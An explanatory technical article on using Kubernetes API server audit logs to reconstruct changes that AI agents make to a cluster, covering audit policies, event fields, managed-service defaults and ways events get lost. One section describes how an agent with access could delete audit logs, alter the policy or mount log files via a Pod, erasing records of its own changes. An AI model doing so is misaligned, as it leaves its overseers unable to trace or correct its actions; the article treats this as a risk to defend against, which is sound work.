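# Kubernetes API server audit logs as a record of cluster changes made by agents

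## What happens when an agent changes a Kubernetes cluster

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running applications across a group of machines, called a cluster. Applications are packaged in containers, each holding a program and the files it needs. Kubernetes assigns containers to machines, restarts containers that fail and replaces old versions with new ones. People and programs change a cluster by sending requests to the API server, which administrators can configure to keep an audit log, a chronological record of the requests it handles. The Kubernetes project announced the current version, 1.37, on 26 August (Kubernetes, 2026), and its release calendar lists version 1.38 for 16 December.

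Some of those requests now come from AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to run a command, read the output and choose the next command. An engineer who has to review or reverse an agent's change needs to know what the agent requested, what the cluster did as a result and what the configuration was beforehand. The agent's transcript normally contains little beyond the command, because the change takes place inside the cluster. The audit log is the main record of what happens there.

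### Objects, the API server and controllers

A cluster's configuration consists of objects. The Kubernetes documentation calls an object a "record of intent." Someone writes down the state they want, and the system keeps working to bring it about. Most objects have a spec, which holds the desired state, and a status, which holds the state the system last observed. A Deployment, for instance, represents an application. If its spec specifies three replicas, Kubernetes runs three copies and replaces any that die. Each copy is a Pod, an object that represents one or more containers running together on one machine. Most objects belong to a namespace, a named compartment of the cluster, and two Deployments in the same namespace cannot share a name. Deleting an object frees its name for reuse, so Kubernetes also gives every object a unique identifier, the UID.

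The API server (kube-apiserver) checks each request and reads or writes the objects. It keeps them in etcd, a database that Kubernetes describes as the store for all API server data. A person at a terminal, a deployment pipeline and Kubernetes' own components all send the same kind of HTTP request to this server, so a log kept there can cover all of them.

A new spec takes effect only when controllers act on it. Controllers are programs that watch objects and act when the actual state differs from the desired one. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which switches the heating on when a room is colder than the setting. Most controllers act by sending further requests to the API server. For example, the Job controller, which handles tasks that run and then stop, sends the API server requests to create Pods rather than running containers itself. The scheduler then assigns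 each Pod to a machine, where a program called the kubelet starts the containers. A change to one object can therefore lead to a series of requests from programs other than the original requester.

Few people write these HTTP requests by hand. The standard command-line tool, kubectl, turns commands into API requests. It accepts direct commands, such as one that changes an image (the packaged file from which a container starts), and manifests, which are files that describe whole objects. Helm, a package manager for Kubernetes, fills in a set of templates, called a chart, and sends the resulting objects to the API server, so one Helm command can create or change dozens of objects. A team that keeps its manifests in Git has a history of them, but direct commands leave no such history, and the Kubernetes documentation lists the missing audit trail as one of their drawbacks.

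### How agents reach a cluster

The simplest arrangement is a coding agent with a shell. Mirantis' *Troubleshooting Kubernetes with AI Agents* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran diagnostic scripts and kubectl commands against a local cluster that the author had deliberately broken. The agent's requests carry whatever credentials kubectl finds on the machine, which may well be those of the engineer who started the agent.

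Other agents don't have kubectl. They call functions on a tool server, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to tools, and the server sends the API requests with its own credentials. The open-source framework kagent works this way. Its published instructions for one ready-made agent state that the agent cannot run kubectl directly and must rely on its 19 tools, one of which patches objects (edits parts of them). kagent's tool server offers Kubernetes and Helm functions and has its own credentials setting and a read-only switch. Very different agents can use the same MCP server software, as a coding agent in an editor, a terminal assistant and kagent do in a Microsoft training lab, Azure Samples' *Managing AKS with AI Agents and MCP*. If they share a running copy of it, their requests may reach the API server under a single identity.

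An agent can also run inside the cluster, as a Pod. Its requests then normally carry the identity of a service account, an account that Kubernetes provides for programs. CNCF's *Building a cluster aware AI agent with Kubernetes Argo CD and GitOps* (2026) describes a read-only agent of this kind that connects outside the cluster only to download its language model at startup. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes a stricter pattern, in which each agent runs as an isolated Job with short-lived credentials. The routes can overlap. For example, kagent runs its agents as Pods and also gives them a tool server.

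In *Can An AI Agent Debug Kubernetes?*, Billey (2026) reports a small test of three such tools for the software company Marmelab. Billey installed a demonstration shop of 12 services on a local cluster and injected five faults. One Pod tried to allocate 250 MB of memory under a limit of about 20 MB, another exited with an error every time it started, a third had a bad image tag, and a fourth had a readiness check that failed because it pointed at a missing page. For the fifth fault, Billey set the replicas of the shop's cart database to zero, after which the whole shop returned errors. The first tool, k8sgpt, explained the faults and suggested fixes. Google's kubectl-ai, instructed not to modify anything, diagnosed the database outage. Only kagent repaired the cluster. Billey writes in the summary that it did so "on its own", but kagent proposed each fix and applied it after Billey approved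 it.

The agent carries out little of such a repair itself. To fix the database fault, for example, it sends one request that raises the replica count in a Deployment's spec from zero to one. Kubernetes' own components then create the Pod, choose a machine for it and start the container.

### What a trace of the agent's shell contains

Consider a case in which every name and value is illustrative. A cluster runs an online shop in the namespace "shop". One of its Deployments, "checkout", has 3 replicas and runs version 1.4 of its image. A CI pipeline, an automated process that builds and releases software, last configured it. An agent has the service account "fixer", which belongs to the namespace "agents". To cure a fault in the shop, the agent moves checkout to version 1.5:

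```
kubectl set image deployment/checkout checkout=registry.example/checkout:1.5 -n shop
```

A complete trace of the agent's shell contains that command, its exit code and one line of output reporting that kubectl has updated the image. An operating-system tracer also records the start of the kubectl process and a network connection to the API server. The connection goes to port 6443 by default and to port 443 in a typical production cluster, according to the Kubernetes access-control overview. TLS encrypts the connection, so captured traffic does not reveal the request. By default, kubectl does not print its HTTP exchanges, but an agent can make it do so by raising the verbosity setting.

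Even a perfect copy of the exchange would not show the result. The API server responds once it has stored the new spec, and kubectl then exits, usually before any new Pod is running. The controllers that replace the three Pods run elsewhere and have their own connections to the API server, so their work doesn't appear in the agent's shell unless the agent later queries the cluster. The command also contains the new version, 1.5, but not the previous one, 1.4, and nothing in it refers to the pipeline.

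Szulik, Schimanski and St. Clair built audit logging into the API server itself. *Auditing*, their design proposal, also considered a logging proxy in front of the server. A proxy would have kept complexity out of the server, but it would have had to decrypt the traffic, and it would have had no information about how the server identified the sender or why it accepted or refused a request.

### The path of one request

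The agent's single command produces at least two API requests. First kubectl reads the Deployment, then it sends a patch that replaces the image.

Once the connection is encrypted, the API server authenticates the request, meaning it determines who sent it. Senders can prove their identity with client certificates or several kinds of token, and service accounts use signed tokens. If no method succeeds, the server rejects the request with HTTP status 401. In the example, the token identifies the sender as fixer.

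The audit code runs next. It compares the request with the audit policy, a list of rules that sets how much detail the log keeps, and begins an audit event if the policy calls for a record. Szulik and colleagues chose this position over running the audit code later, as part of admission control, because code there has no access to the response and never runs for a request that the server has already refused permission. Running the audit code earlier means the log can include refusals. This is useful with agents because an agent's attempt to delete something it has no right to delete can appear in the log even though nothing in the cluster changed.

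The server then checks whether fixer is authorised to patch Deployments in the namespace shop. An administrator can configure several authorisation modules, and approval by any one is enough. If none approves, the server returns status 403.

The server then applies the patch to the stored Deployment and passes the result to admission control, a set of modules that can inspect an object and change or reject it. If any module rejects the object, the request fails. Requests that only read objects skip this step. Because the modules can fill in or change fields, the Deployment that is stored may differ from the one the agent requested. Finally, the server validates the object, writes it to etcd and returns the updated Deployment to kubectl with status 200.

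### The audit event

An audit event is a JSON entry that describes a request at one stage of its handling. Kubernetes' *Auditing* defines four stages. The server generates a RequestReceived event before it passes the request on for further handling, and a ResponseComplete event when it has sent the whole response. It generates a ResponseStarted event after sending the response headers but before sending the body, and only for long-running requests such as a watch, in which a client holds a connection open to receive changes as they happen. It generates a Panic event if its code crashes while handling the request.

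The patch to checkout therefore produces two events if all goes well, or just one where the policy omits the RequestReceived stage, as the sample policy in the documentation does. Its ResponseComplete event, cut down to the basic fields and with illustrative values throughout, might look like this:

```json
{
  "kind": "Event",
  "apiVersion": "audit.k8s.io/v1",
  "level": "Metadata",
  "auditID": "5c1f7a52-3d0e-4b7e-9a41-0f6d2b8c9e17",
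  "stage": "ResponseComplete",
  "verb": "patch",
  "user": { "username": "system:serviceaccount:agents:fixer" },
  "objectRef": {
    "resource": "deployments",
    "namespace": "shop",
    "name": "checkout",
    "apiGroup": "apps",
    "apiVersion": "v1"
  },
  "responseStatus": { "code": 200 },
  "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-12-01T10:15:04.118200Z",
  "stageTimestamp": "2026-12-01T10:15:04.141900Z"
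}
```

The word "Event" in the first line refers to an audit event, which the API server writes to a file or sends to an external service. Kubernetes also has separate Event objects, which report occurrences such as a failed image download and which kubectl can list like any other object.

Each request has an auditID, which appears in every event about that request. Kubernetes' *audit_init.go* (2021), the source file that handles auditIDs, generates a random one unless the client supplies its own in the Audit-ID header. The server normally returns the auditID in the response, so a client that saves its response headers can later find its request in the log. Because a client can also reuse an old auditID, Szulik and colleagues advise anyone who groups events by auditID to compare the URL, source address and time as well. Requests that controllers send afterwards have their own auditIDs.

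Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* defines the remaining fields. The `verb` is Kubernetes' name for the operation, here `patch`; kubectl's earlier read of the Deployment would have the verb `get`. The `objectRef` identifies the target by resource type, namespace, name and API group. Together with the username, these fields show that `fixer` patched the Deployment `checkout` in the `shop` namespace, but not that the image changed, because the Metadata level omits the request and response bodies.

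The responseStatus holds the HTTP status code and, for an error, a message. A code of 200 on the patch normally means that the API server accepted and stored it. It doesn't show that version 1.5 works, because a patch naming a nonexistent image tag, like the one in Billey's broken cluster, would ordinarily get the same code. If a request ends before the server sends any status or body, Kubernetes' *audit.go* (2016) fills in a code of 200 with the message "Connection closed early", so an investigator should check for a message even when the code is 200.

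Both timestamps come from the API server, not the agent's machine. The requestReceivedTimestamp is when the request arrived, and the stageTimestamp is when it reached the stage recorded in the event. The two are equal in a RequestReceived event. In a ResponseComplete event, the difference between them is how long the server took to handle the request, which was 23.7 milliseconds in the example. For requests that take longer than half a second, the server can add a breakdown of the delay. Neither timestamp shows when the three Pods started running version 1.5, which could happen seconds or minutes later, or never.

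## Audit policy: which requests are recorded, and in how much detail

Whether the log shows that the agent changed checkout's image depends on the audit policy. An administrator passes this policy to the API server as a YAML file with the `--audit-policy-file` flag. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the server logs no events if the flag is missing.

### The four levels

Each rule in the policy assigns one of four levels. At None, the API server writes no event for the request. At Metadata, it writes an event like the one in the previous section. Request adds the body that the client sent, in a field called `requestObject`. For the change to checkout, the body is a short patch, which looks like this once cut to its essentials:

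```json
"requestObject": {
  "spec": { "template": { "spec": {
    "containers": [
      { "name": "checkout", "image": "registry.example/checkout:1.5" }
    ]
  } } }
}
```

RequestResponse adds `responseObject`, the body that the API server returned. In this case it is the whole Deployment after the change, including the three replicas and every setting that the agent did not change.

A `get` request normally has no body, so the Request level records nothing more than Metadata, while RequestResponse copies the entire object into the log. When kubectl reads checkout just before patching it, the logged copy still contains version 1.4. No level records bodies for requests that don't concern objects, such as a query for the server's version.

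### How rules match

The API server compares each request with the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. A request that matches no rule gets the level None, so a policy normally needs a catch-all rule at the end.

A rule can list users, user groups, verbs, resource types and namespaces. A request has to match an entry in every list in the rule, and a missing list matches anything. Resource types belong to API groups, families of related types. Deployments are in the group `apps`. Pods, Secrets (which hold passwords and keys) and ConfigMaps (which hold ordinary settings) are in the core group, whose name in a policy is an empty string.

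API groups are easy to get wrong. The sample policy in the Kubernetes documentation logs changes to Pods at RequestResponse, and a later rule logs most other objects in the core and `extensions` groups at Request. Deployments were once in `extensions` but have since moved to `apps`, a group the sample doesn't mention. If an administrator copied the sample, the patch to the checkout Deployment would fall through to the catch-all rule and be logged only at Metadata.

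Subresources cause a similar problem. These are separate addresses for part of an object or for an operation on it, and a rule for `deployments` doesn't cover them. For instance, `kubectl scale` changes the number of replicas through `deployments/scale`. If an agent used it to repair a database that someone had scaled to zero, as in Billey's test, a rule for `deployments` alone wouldn't cover that request. According to the Kubernetes field reference, the pattern `*/scale` matches all `scale` subresources.

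The `omitStages` setting lists stages for which the server writes no event, even when a rule has selected the request. An administrator can set it for the whole policy and for individual rules, and the server omits events for any stage listed in either place. Omitting `RequestReceived` saves space, but that event may be the only record of a request if the API server stops while handling it.

The other setting, `omitManagedFields`, removes the managed fields from the request and response bodies. These fields record which client last set each part of an object. They can take up a lot of space, but they help an investigator trace where a value came from. The server includes them unless the policy omits them. For this setting, a value in a rule overrides the value for the whole policy.

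### A policy for a cluster with agents

The following policy is a starting point for a self-managed cluster like the one in the example.

```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
omitStages: ["RequestReceived"]
rules:
  # 1. Passwords and tokens: no bodies
  - level: Metadata
    resources:
      - group: ""
        resources: ["secrets", "serviceaccounts/token"]
      - group: "authentication.k8s.io"
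        resources: ["tokenreviews"]

  # 2. Heartbeats from the cluster's machines: no events
  - level: None
    userGroups: ["system:nodes"]
    resources:
      - group: "coordination.k8s.io"
        resources: ["leases"]

  # 3. Status reports from the machines: request body only
  - level: Request
    userGroups: ["system:nodes"]
    verbs: ["update", "patch"]
    resources:
      - group: ""
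        resources: ["nodes/status", "pods/status"]

  # 4. All other writes, whoever sends them: both bodies
  - level: RequestResponse
    verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete", "deletecollection"]

  # 5. The agent's reads of Deployments and related types
  - level: RequestResponse
    users: ["system:serviceaccount:agents:fixer"]
    verbs: ["get"]
    resources:
      - group: "apps"

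  # 6. Everything else
  - level: Metadata
```

Rule 4 has no list of users, so it covers the agent's patch, the pipeline's earlier changes to checkout and the requests that controllers send to replace the Pods. An investigator may need all of these to reconstruct an earlier state. The rule has no list of resource types either, so it also covers custom resources, which are object types that add-ons define, such as the Application type in the deployment tool Argo CD.

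Rule 3 records the reports that each machine's kubelet sends about its Pods, so the log shows when the new containers became ready. It uses the Request level, which omits the response, because the response would repeat the whole Pod. Rule 5 records the copy of checkout that kubectl reads before it sends the patch.

Rule 1 has to come before rule 4, which would otherwise log the contents of every new Secret. Those contents are only base64-encoded, which anyone can reverse, so logging full bodies would put a second copy of the cluster's passwords in the log store, where quite possibly more people could read them. Rule 1 also covers two kinds of request that expose working credentials. A request for a service account token returns the token in the response body, and a token review, which checks whether a token is valid, includes the token in the request body.

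The drawback is that the team can't restore a Secret from the log. If the agent overwrites a database password, the event shows which account did it and when, but not the old or new password. The team has to keep the old value somewhere else, such as a password manager or an encrypted backup.

ConfigMaps hold settings that an agent is likely to edit during a repair, but people sometimes put credentials in them too. The policy above logs ConfigMaps in full, which is sensible only if the team keeps credentials out of them. Deployments carry the same risk, because a password typed into a Deployment's environment variables will appear in the log whenever the policy records that Deployment's body.

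### How one early rule can hide the agent's changes

Suppose the log grows too fast, and an administrator notices that most of the entries come from service accounts. The administrator adds this rule at the top of the policy:

```yaml
  - level: None
    userGroups: ["system:serviceaccounts"]
```

Every service account in the cluster, including fixer, belongs to this group. The API server now applies the new rule to the agent's patch and never reaches rule 4. The patch still succeeds and kubectl still prints its usual line, but the log doesn't record the change. Entries from engineers and from the cluster's machines keep arriving, so the log looks healthy. Kubernetes' built-in controllers commonly use service accounts too, and when they do, their changes also go unrecorded.

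Setting the new rule to Metadata would be a subtler mistake, because the agent's entries would still appear, but without their bodies. A better rule would cover only the verbs `get`, `list` and `watch`, and would sit below rule 5. This would remove many of the controllers' reads and leave all the writes. An administrator can test any edit to the policy by making a harmless change with the agent's credentials and checking that the event appears in the log store with its bodies.

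### Kubo's failed reconstruction

Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) describes a team that had started running an AI agent as a Pod on an in-house cluster with K3s, a lightweight version of Kubernetes. The team saw signs that the agent had done something to the cluster's resources, and checked the audit log to find out whether it had made an unintended change. The log showed only that a certain service account had called the API at a certain time.

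The account gives two separate causes. The audit policy was close to the Metadata level, so the events did not include the content of the requests. Several agent tasks also shared a service account or token, so the events did not show which task had made the change. Identifying both the change and the task would have required a higher audit level and separate accounts. The team also wanted to know what the agent was trying to accomplish and how it had reached its decision. No audit level records that, so it has to come from the agent's transcript.

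This is a vendor's account of its own cluster, in a post that also mentions Captain.AI, Hexabase's platform for running agents. Its description of the two gaps fits the way audit levels work. Its claim that many clusters default to something near Metadata needs qualifying, because Kubernetes itself logs no audit events without a policy file. Any such default comes from a distribution, a provider or an administrator. Kubo also acknowledges that K3s can log at RequestResponse, and cites setup instructions from Rancher, a cluster management platform.

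### What managed services record

On a self-managed cluster, the administrator writes the policy and decides where the events go and how long to keep them. On a managed service, the cloud provider runs the API server, and customers have fewer choices.

Google supplies the policy file for Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE). Google Cloud's *Audit policy* says that GKE generally logs writes at RequestResponse, but logs Secrets, ConfigMaps and token reviews at Metadata. The log would therefore include the request and response bodies for the patch to checkout, but not for a change to a ConfigMap. GKE then uses a second policy to sort the entries into two logs. Creations, updates and deletions go to the Admin Activity log, which is free. Reads and status updates go to the Data Access log, which costs money and depends on the project's settings. If an investigator can find the agent's patch but no status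 updates showing the new Pods starting, the project may not be keeping Data Access entries.

Amazon's Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS) has a very similar policy. AWS's *Auditing and logging* (2026) prints it in full in an edition for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud. The policy logs most writes to 18 listed API groups, including `apps`, at RequestResponse. It logs Secrets and ConfigMaps at Metadata, except for changes to `aws-auth`, a ConfigMap that links AWS identities to permissions in the cluster. It also logs all other API groups, including those of custom resources, at Metadata. If an agent edits an Argo CD Application on EKS, the log therefore records the edit but not what the agent changed.

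EKS customers also have to turn on the audit log. AWS's *Send control plane logs to CloudWatch Logs* lists five types of log, all off by default, which customers can only turn on or off. Entries normally reach CloudWatch, Amazon's log service, within a few minutes, but AWS describes delivery as "best effort". Customers who need their own policy can use EKS Anywhere, where they run the control plane themselves. AWS's *Configure Kubernetes Audit Policy* explains how to replace the default policy through the `auditPolicyContent` field.

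Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) does not send audit logs to storage until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, according to Microsoft's monitoring guide. The customer can then collect all audit entries (`kube-audit`) or a smaller set that leaves out `get` and `list` requests (`kube-audit-admin`). The smaller set includes the agent's patch but not kubectl's earlier read of the Deployment. The full audit table has a column for each event's audit level, according to Microsoft's reference for that table, so a customer can make a test change and see how much detail AKS keeps for that type of object.

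### How events disappear after the policy selects them

The API server sends the events selected by the policy to storage through two types of backend. The log backend writes them to a file on the server's own machine, and the webhook backend sends them over HTTP to another service. If a cluster has several API servers, each one produces a separate stream of events, and an investigator needs the streams from all of them.

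The log backend works in blocking mode by default, so the API server tries to write the event before it finishes responding to the client. This doesn't guarantee a record of every change, because the Kubernetes source code ignores errors from the backend in this mode. If the disk is full, for example, the agent's patch can succeed without leaving an event.

A stricter mode, `blocking-strict`, rejects a request if the server can't log its RequestReceived event. The policy above omits that stage for every rule, so strict mode would not reject any requests for this reason. An administrator who wants strict mode for writes has to remove the policy-wide `omitStages` and set it only on the rules for other requests. The server generates the RequestReceived event before it processes the body, so the event shows that fixer tried to patch checkout but doesn't include the new image. If the server later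 fails to log the ResponseComplete event, the change is already in etcd. In strict mode, a full disk can also block changes to the cluster, possibly including the ones an engineer needs to make to fix the disk problem.

By default, the webhook backend uses batch mode, so the API server holds events in memory and sends them in groups. Responses don't have to wait for the log, but a crash can destroy unsent events. The buffer can also overflow. By default it holds 10,000 events, and the server sends up to 10 batches of 400 a second on average, or 4,000 events. If a busy cluster produced 5,000 events a second, the buffer would fill in about ten seconds and the server would start dropping events. This is most likely during a burst of activity, such as a large rollout, which may be the period an investigator cares about.

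Size limits can remove the bodies from an event. Both backends can truncate events, but this feature is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, the server removes both bodies from any event larger than about 100 KB, and discards the event if it is still too large. External log stores also have limits. CloudWatch accepts entries of up to 1 MB, but a Kubernetes request can be as large as 1.5 MiB, and AWS warns that larger entries may arrive truncated or with metadata only. An event at RequestResponse can hold two nearly identical copies of an object, so an object slightly larger than half a megabyte could exceed CloudWatch's limit. In AKS, Microsoft replaces a body that is too large with the text "skipped-too-big-size-object". A typical Deployment is far smaller than any of these limits, but a large ConfigMap may not be.

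Log rotation deletes older events that the server has written. The log backend starts a new file when the current one reaches a set size. Three flags set that size, the number of old files to keep and their maximum age in days. An example configuration from the security company Trend Micro keeps 10 old files of 100 MB each, or about 1 GB of history. How much time that covers depends on traffic. A tuning example in the Kubernetes documentation assumes 200 events a second. At that rate, if each event took up 2 KB, a modest size for events with request or response bodies, 1 GB would cover about 42 minutes.

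An age limit alone doesn't ensure that audit events are kept long enough. STIG Viewer's *V-242464* (2025) reproduces a check from a Kubernetes security guide used by the US Department of Defense, which a server fails if its age limit is missing or below 30 days. The age limit is the maximum time that the server keeps an old file, so a server with a limit of 30 days and 10 old files can pass the check and still delete the record of an agent's change within the hour. To keep events for longer, the team has to allow more files or copy the events to another store before rotation removes them.

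### Metrics, memory and volume

The API server publishes counters that can reveal some of these losses. Debian's packaged copy of the Kubernetes source file *metrics.go* contains their definitions. `apiserver_audit_event_total` counts the events that the server generates and sends to a backend, and `apiserver_audit_error_total` counts those it failed to record properly. For each failure, the server also writes a summary of the affected events to its debug log, so an investigator may be able to identify the missing requests. In strict mode, `apiserver_audit_requests_rejected_total` counts the requests the server refused because of a logging error.

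These counters do not show a bad rule, because the server is working correctly when it follows one. `apiserver_audit_level_total` is more useful for that because it counts requests by audit level, so the misplaced rule for service accounts would cause a sharp rise at the `None` level. None of the four counters shows events lost through rotation, or lost from an outside store after the backend has delivered them.

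More detailed logging takes more storage, and the API server also uses extra memory for each request it audits, in an amount that depends on the configuration. On managed services, storage is usually the larger expense. Microsoft warns of "substantial cost" from AKS audit logs in particular, and suggests collecting the set that excludes `get` and `list` requests or using a cheaper storage tier. *Using Stream Analytics to Filter AKS Control Plane Logs* (Griffith, 2025), written by a Microsoft engineer, calls it "cost prohibitive" to send everything to Log Analytics, Azure's searchable log store. It proposes streaming the events through a filter to pick out the important ones and putting the rest in cheap storage. Its example filter selects requests in one namespace that the API server refused with status 403.

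For agents, keeping the remaining events in cheap storage matters at least as much as filtering for refused requests. The filter would catch an agent that tried to exceed its permissions, but fixer had permission to patch checkout. Its event would go to cheap storage with the controllers' events, where someone could still find it weeks later. If the team dropped those events to save money, it would have a record of the agent's refused requests but little about the ones that succeeded.

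### Keeping the agent away from the policy and the log

An agent that can edit the audit policy or delete log files can remove the evidence of its own changes. This can happen without a bad motive, since an agent told to free up disk space might reasonably choose to delete a directory full of old audit logs. hoop.dev, which makes an access gateway for agents, says the most important property of an agent's audit log is that the agent cannot alter it.

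On a self-managed cluster, the audit policy and log are usually files on the machine that runs the API server. The server creates the log file with permissions that let only its owner read or write it, but this does little to stop an agent with administrator rights on the machine. An agent with permission to create Pods may also be able to reach the files by creating a Pod on that machine and mounting their directory in it. Changes to the policy file take effect when the server restarts and reloads it. Editing the file is not an API request, so it leaves no audit event, and teams need another record of the file's history, such as version control.

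On a managed service, an agent with sufficient cloud permissions can disable audit logging. The AWS command-line tool can turn off an EKS cluster's audit log with one command, and an Azure account with enough rights can delete the diagnostic setting. An agent that only repairs applications needs neither permission. The safest arrangement is to send events promptly to a store in a separate account for which the agent has no credentials. The agent shouldn't have read access to the store either, because full request and response bodies contain configuration from every namespace, including those the agent can't read through the API server.

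## Request and response bodies: what they show about a change

At the RequestResponse level, the event for the agent's patch contains both the request body (`requestObject`) and the response body (`responseObject`). Kubernetes records the request body before the server converts it between API versions, fills in default values, runs admission control or merges a patch into the stored object, so the request body can be a fragment that isn't a valid object on its own. Kubernetes records the response body after those steps, and for most successful writes it is the whole object in its new state.

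Neither the request body nor the response body is meant to hold the object as it was before the request. Szulik and colleagues' proposal for Kubernetes auditing included a fifth level, StorageObject, which would have logged each object before and after the change, but Kubernetes has no such level today. To learn that checkout previously ran version 1.4, an investigator has to look elsewhere, usually in an earlier event about the same object.

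### The patch to checkout and the response

The table compares the two bodies for the change to checkout, with illustrative values.

| Field | Request body | Response body |
|---|---|---|
| Container name | `checkout` | `checkout` |
| Image | `registry.example/checkout:1.5` | `registry.example/checkout:1.5` |
| `spec.replicas` | absent | 3 |
| `metadata.resourceVersion` | absent | 90417 |
| `metadata.generation` | absent | 8 |
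| `status.observedGeneration` | absent | 7 |
| `status.readyReplicas` | absent | 3 |

The patch includes the container's name, although the name hasn't changed, because Kubernetes uses it to find the right entry in the list of containers. The built-in kubectl examples in NetApp's published copy of the source code call it a "merge key".

`resourceVersion` changes every time the server writes the object. `generation` goes up when the spec changes, and `observedGeneration` is the last generation that the Deployment controller has processed. Here the controller is still one generation behind, so the status describes the cluster before the rollout. The three ready replicas are running version 1.4, but someone who sees "1.5" and "3 ready" in the same response could easily conclude that the new version works.

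The response body also depends on the format the client asked for. A plain `kubectl get` asks the server for a table, and the event contains that table instead of the full objects. A Red Hat bug report describes a command that listed about 30 Pods and added 296 KB to the audit log. Managed fields took up most of that space, but the entry also contained column definitions and descriptions. Before `set image` makes its change, kubectl fetches the full Deployment. If the agent had only listed the Deployments with a plain `kubectl get`, the log would contain far less of the old spec.

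### Creating and replacing objects

For a `create` request, the request body is the object as the client wrote it. The response adds a UID, a creation time and the default values. For example, if a Deployment manifest doesn't specify the number of replicas, the request body has no `replicas` field and the response has the default of 1.

A client can also supply just the first part of a name and let the server generate the rest, which is how controllers usually create a Deployment's Pods. The full name is then in the response, but it may be missing from the event's `objectRef`. *Sharpening Kubernetes Audit Logs with Context Awareness* (Franzil, Armani and colleagues, 2025) notes that this field is not always fully populated. In the paper's three-node test cluster, the event for creating a Deployment was about 4,700 characters long.

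An `update` request, which clients send as an HTTP PUT, replaces the whole object. The request body contains the complete object but doesn't show which fields the client changed, so an investigator has to compare it with an earlier copy. According to the Kubernetes API documentation, clients should include the `resourceVersion` of the copy they edited. If the object has changed since that version, the server rejects the update with status 409. When a successful update includes a `resourceVersion`, that value therefore identifies the version it replaced.

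Updates can also remove settings by accident. A client built with an old library may not recognise a newer field and may drop it when it sends the object back. The field is then missing from both the request and response bodies, so neither shows that it was removed.

A request with a misspelled field can succeed without making the intended change. Suppose an agent's tool server sends `replica: 5` instead of `replicas: 5`. By default, the API server drops the unknown field, processes the rest of the request and sends a warning in a response header. Audit events have no field for response headers, so the log would show `replica: 5` in the request body, a status code of 200 and the old number of replicas in the response body, but not the warning. kubectl avoids this by asking for strict validation, which makes the server reject the request with status 400.

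### Four patch formats

A `patch` request changes part of an object. Kubernetes accepts four patch formats, and the client indicates the format in the Content-Type header, which the audit event doesn't include. In an older version of the server code, hosted by Apache, the function that logs a patch stores it as it arrived and labels it as JSON. An investigator therefore has to infer the format, mainly from the shape of the body.

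JSON Patch is the easiest to recognise, because the body is an array of operations. The Kubernetes auditing guide describes patch bodies in general this way, but the description fits only this format. A JSON Patch for checkout might look like this:

```json
[
  { "op": "test",
    "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/image",
    "value": "registry.example/checkout:1.4" },
  { "op": "replace",
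    "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/image",
    "value": "registry.example/checkout:1.5" }
]
```

The first operation is an optional test that few clients include. It makes the whole request fail unless the current image is version 1.4, so a successful request in the log is direct evidence of the earlier value. The path identifies the container by its position in the list, so an investigator needs a copy of the object to be sure which container that is.

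JSON merge patch and strategic merge patch both use a partial object, so identical request bodies can have very different effects. A strategic merge patch, the format that `kubectl set image` uses, matches containers by name and changes just the image, whereas a JSON merge patch replaces the entire list. If an agent sent the short body from the previous section as a JSON merge patch, checkout's container would lose its environment variables, ports and memory limits, and only the response would show the loss. Custom resources don't have this ambiguity because they don't support strategic merge patches.

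With server-side apply, the client sends all the fields it wants to control, whether or not their values have changed, and the server works out the differences. If a client applied an environment variable last week and leaves it out today, the server normally removes the variable, even though the request body contains no instruction to remove it. The same kind of request creates the object if it doesn't exist. In that case, the audit event still has the verb `patch`, but the status code is 201 instead of 200.

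Server-side apply also detects conflicts. If the pipeline controls checkout's image through server-side apply and an agent tries to apply a different one, the server returns 409. The agent can override the conflict by adding `force=true` to the URL. Every audit event, even at the Metadata level, includes the URL in `requestURI`, so an investigator can see that the client overrode any conflicts.

### Deletions

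The request body of a `delete` contains options, such as how long to wait before killing a Pod's containers, but not the object being deleted. According to Kubernetes' *delete.go* (2017), the source file that handles deletions, clients may put the options in the URL instead, in which case the event has no request body.

The `ReturnDeletedObject` setting, described in Kubernetes' *package registry*, determines whether the response to a delete request contains the deleted object or a short Status message reporting success. The server returns the object when a Pod is deleted, but normally returns only a Status for a Deployment, so if the agent deleted the checkout Deployment, the event would contain its name but none of its configuration.

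The server does return the object when a deletion takes time. An object can have finalizers, entries that keep it in the cluster until a controller has finished some cleanup. When a client deletes such an object, the server sets its deletion timestamp and leaves it in place. In Red Hat's *Successful deletion of namespace returns Namespace schema, not Status*, a user reported that deleting a namespace returned the Namespace itself, in the phase "Terminating", instead of the Status described in the API specification. Deleting a Deployment with `--cascade=foreground` also returns the whole object, including the spec, because that option adds a finalizer.

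The status code doesn't reliably show whether a deletion is finished or pending. Kubernetes' *Finalizers* says that the server returns 202 for an object with finalizers, but in the code it does so only if the client also set an older option, `orphanDependents`, to false. kubectl doesn't use that option, so its pending deletions get a 200. The object disappears later, when a controller removes the last finalizer. The controller does this with an update or patch request, so a search for `delete` events would not find when the object was removed.

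A `deletecollection` request deletes many objects of one type and produces one event rather than one per object. Any filter that selects the objects is in the URL. If the request succeeds, the response lists the deleted objects, so deleting all of a namespace's Deployments this way can leave a better record than deleting one. But the operation isn't atomic, so the server can delete some of the objects and then return an error that doesn't list them.

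### From kubectl commands to API requests

The audit event has no field for the command the agent typed, so an investigator who has the agent's transcript needs to know which requests to look for. The table lists the write requests that common commands produce by default.

| Command | Write requests | Request body |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl set image` | `patch` | Container name and new image |
| `kubectl edit` | `patch`, once the editor closes | Edited fields |
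| `kubectl scale` | `patch` on the `scale` subresource | New number of replicas |
| `kubectl apply` | `create` for a new object, otherwise `patch` | Manifest, or the differences |
| `kubectl apply --server-side` | `patch` | Manifest |
| `kubectl delete` | `delete` for each object | Deletion options |
| `kubectl drain` | `patch` on the Node, then `create` on `pods/eviction` for each Pod | "Unschedulable" setting, then the name of each Pod |
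| `kubectl exec` | `get` or `create` on `pods/exec` | None |

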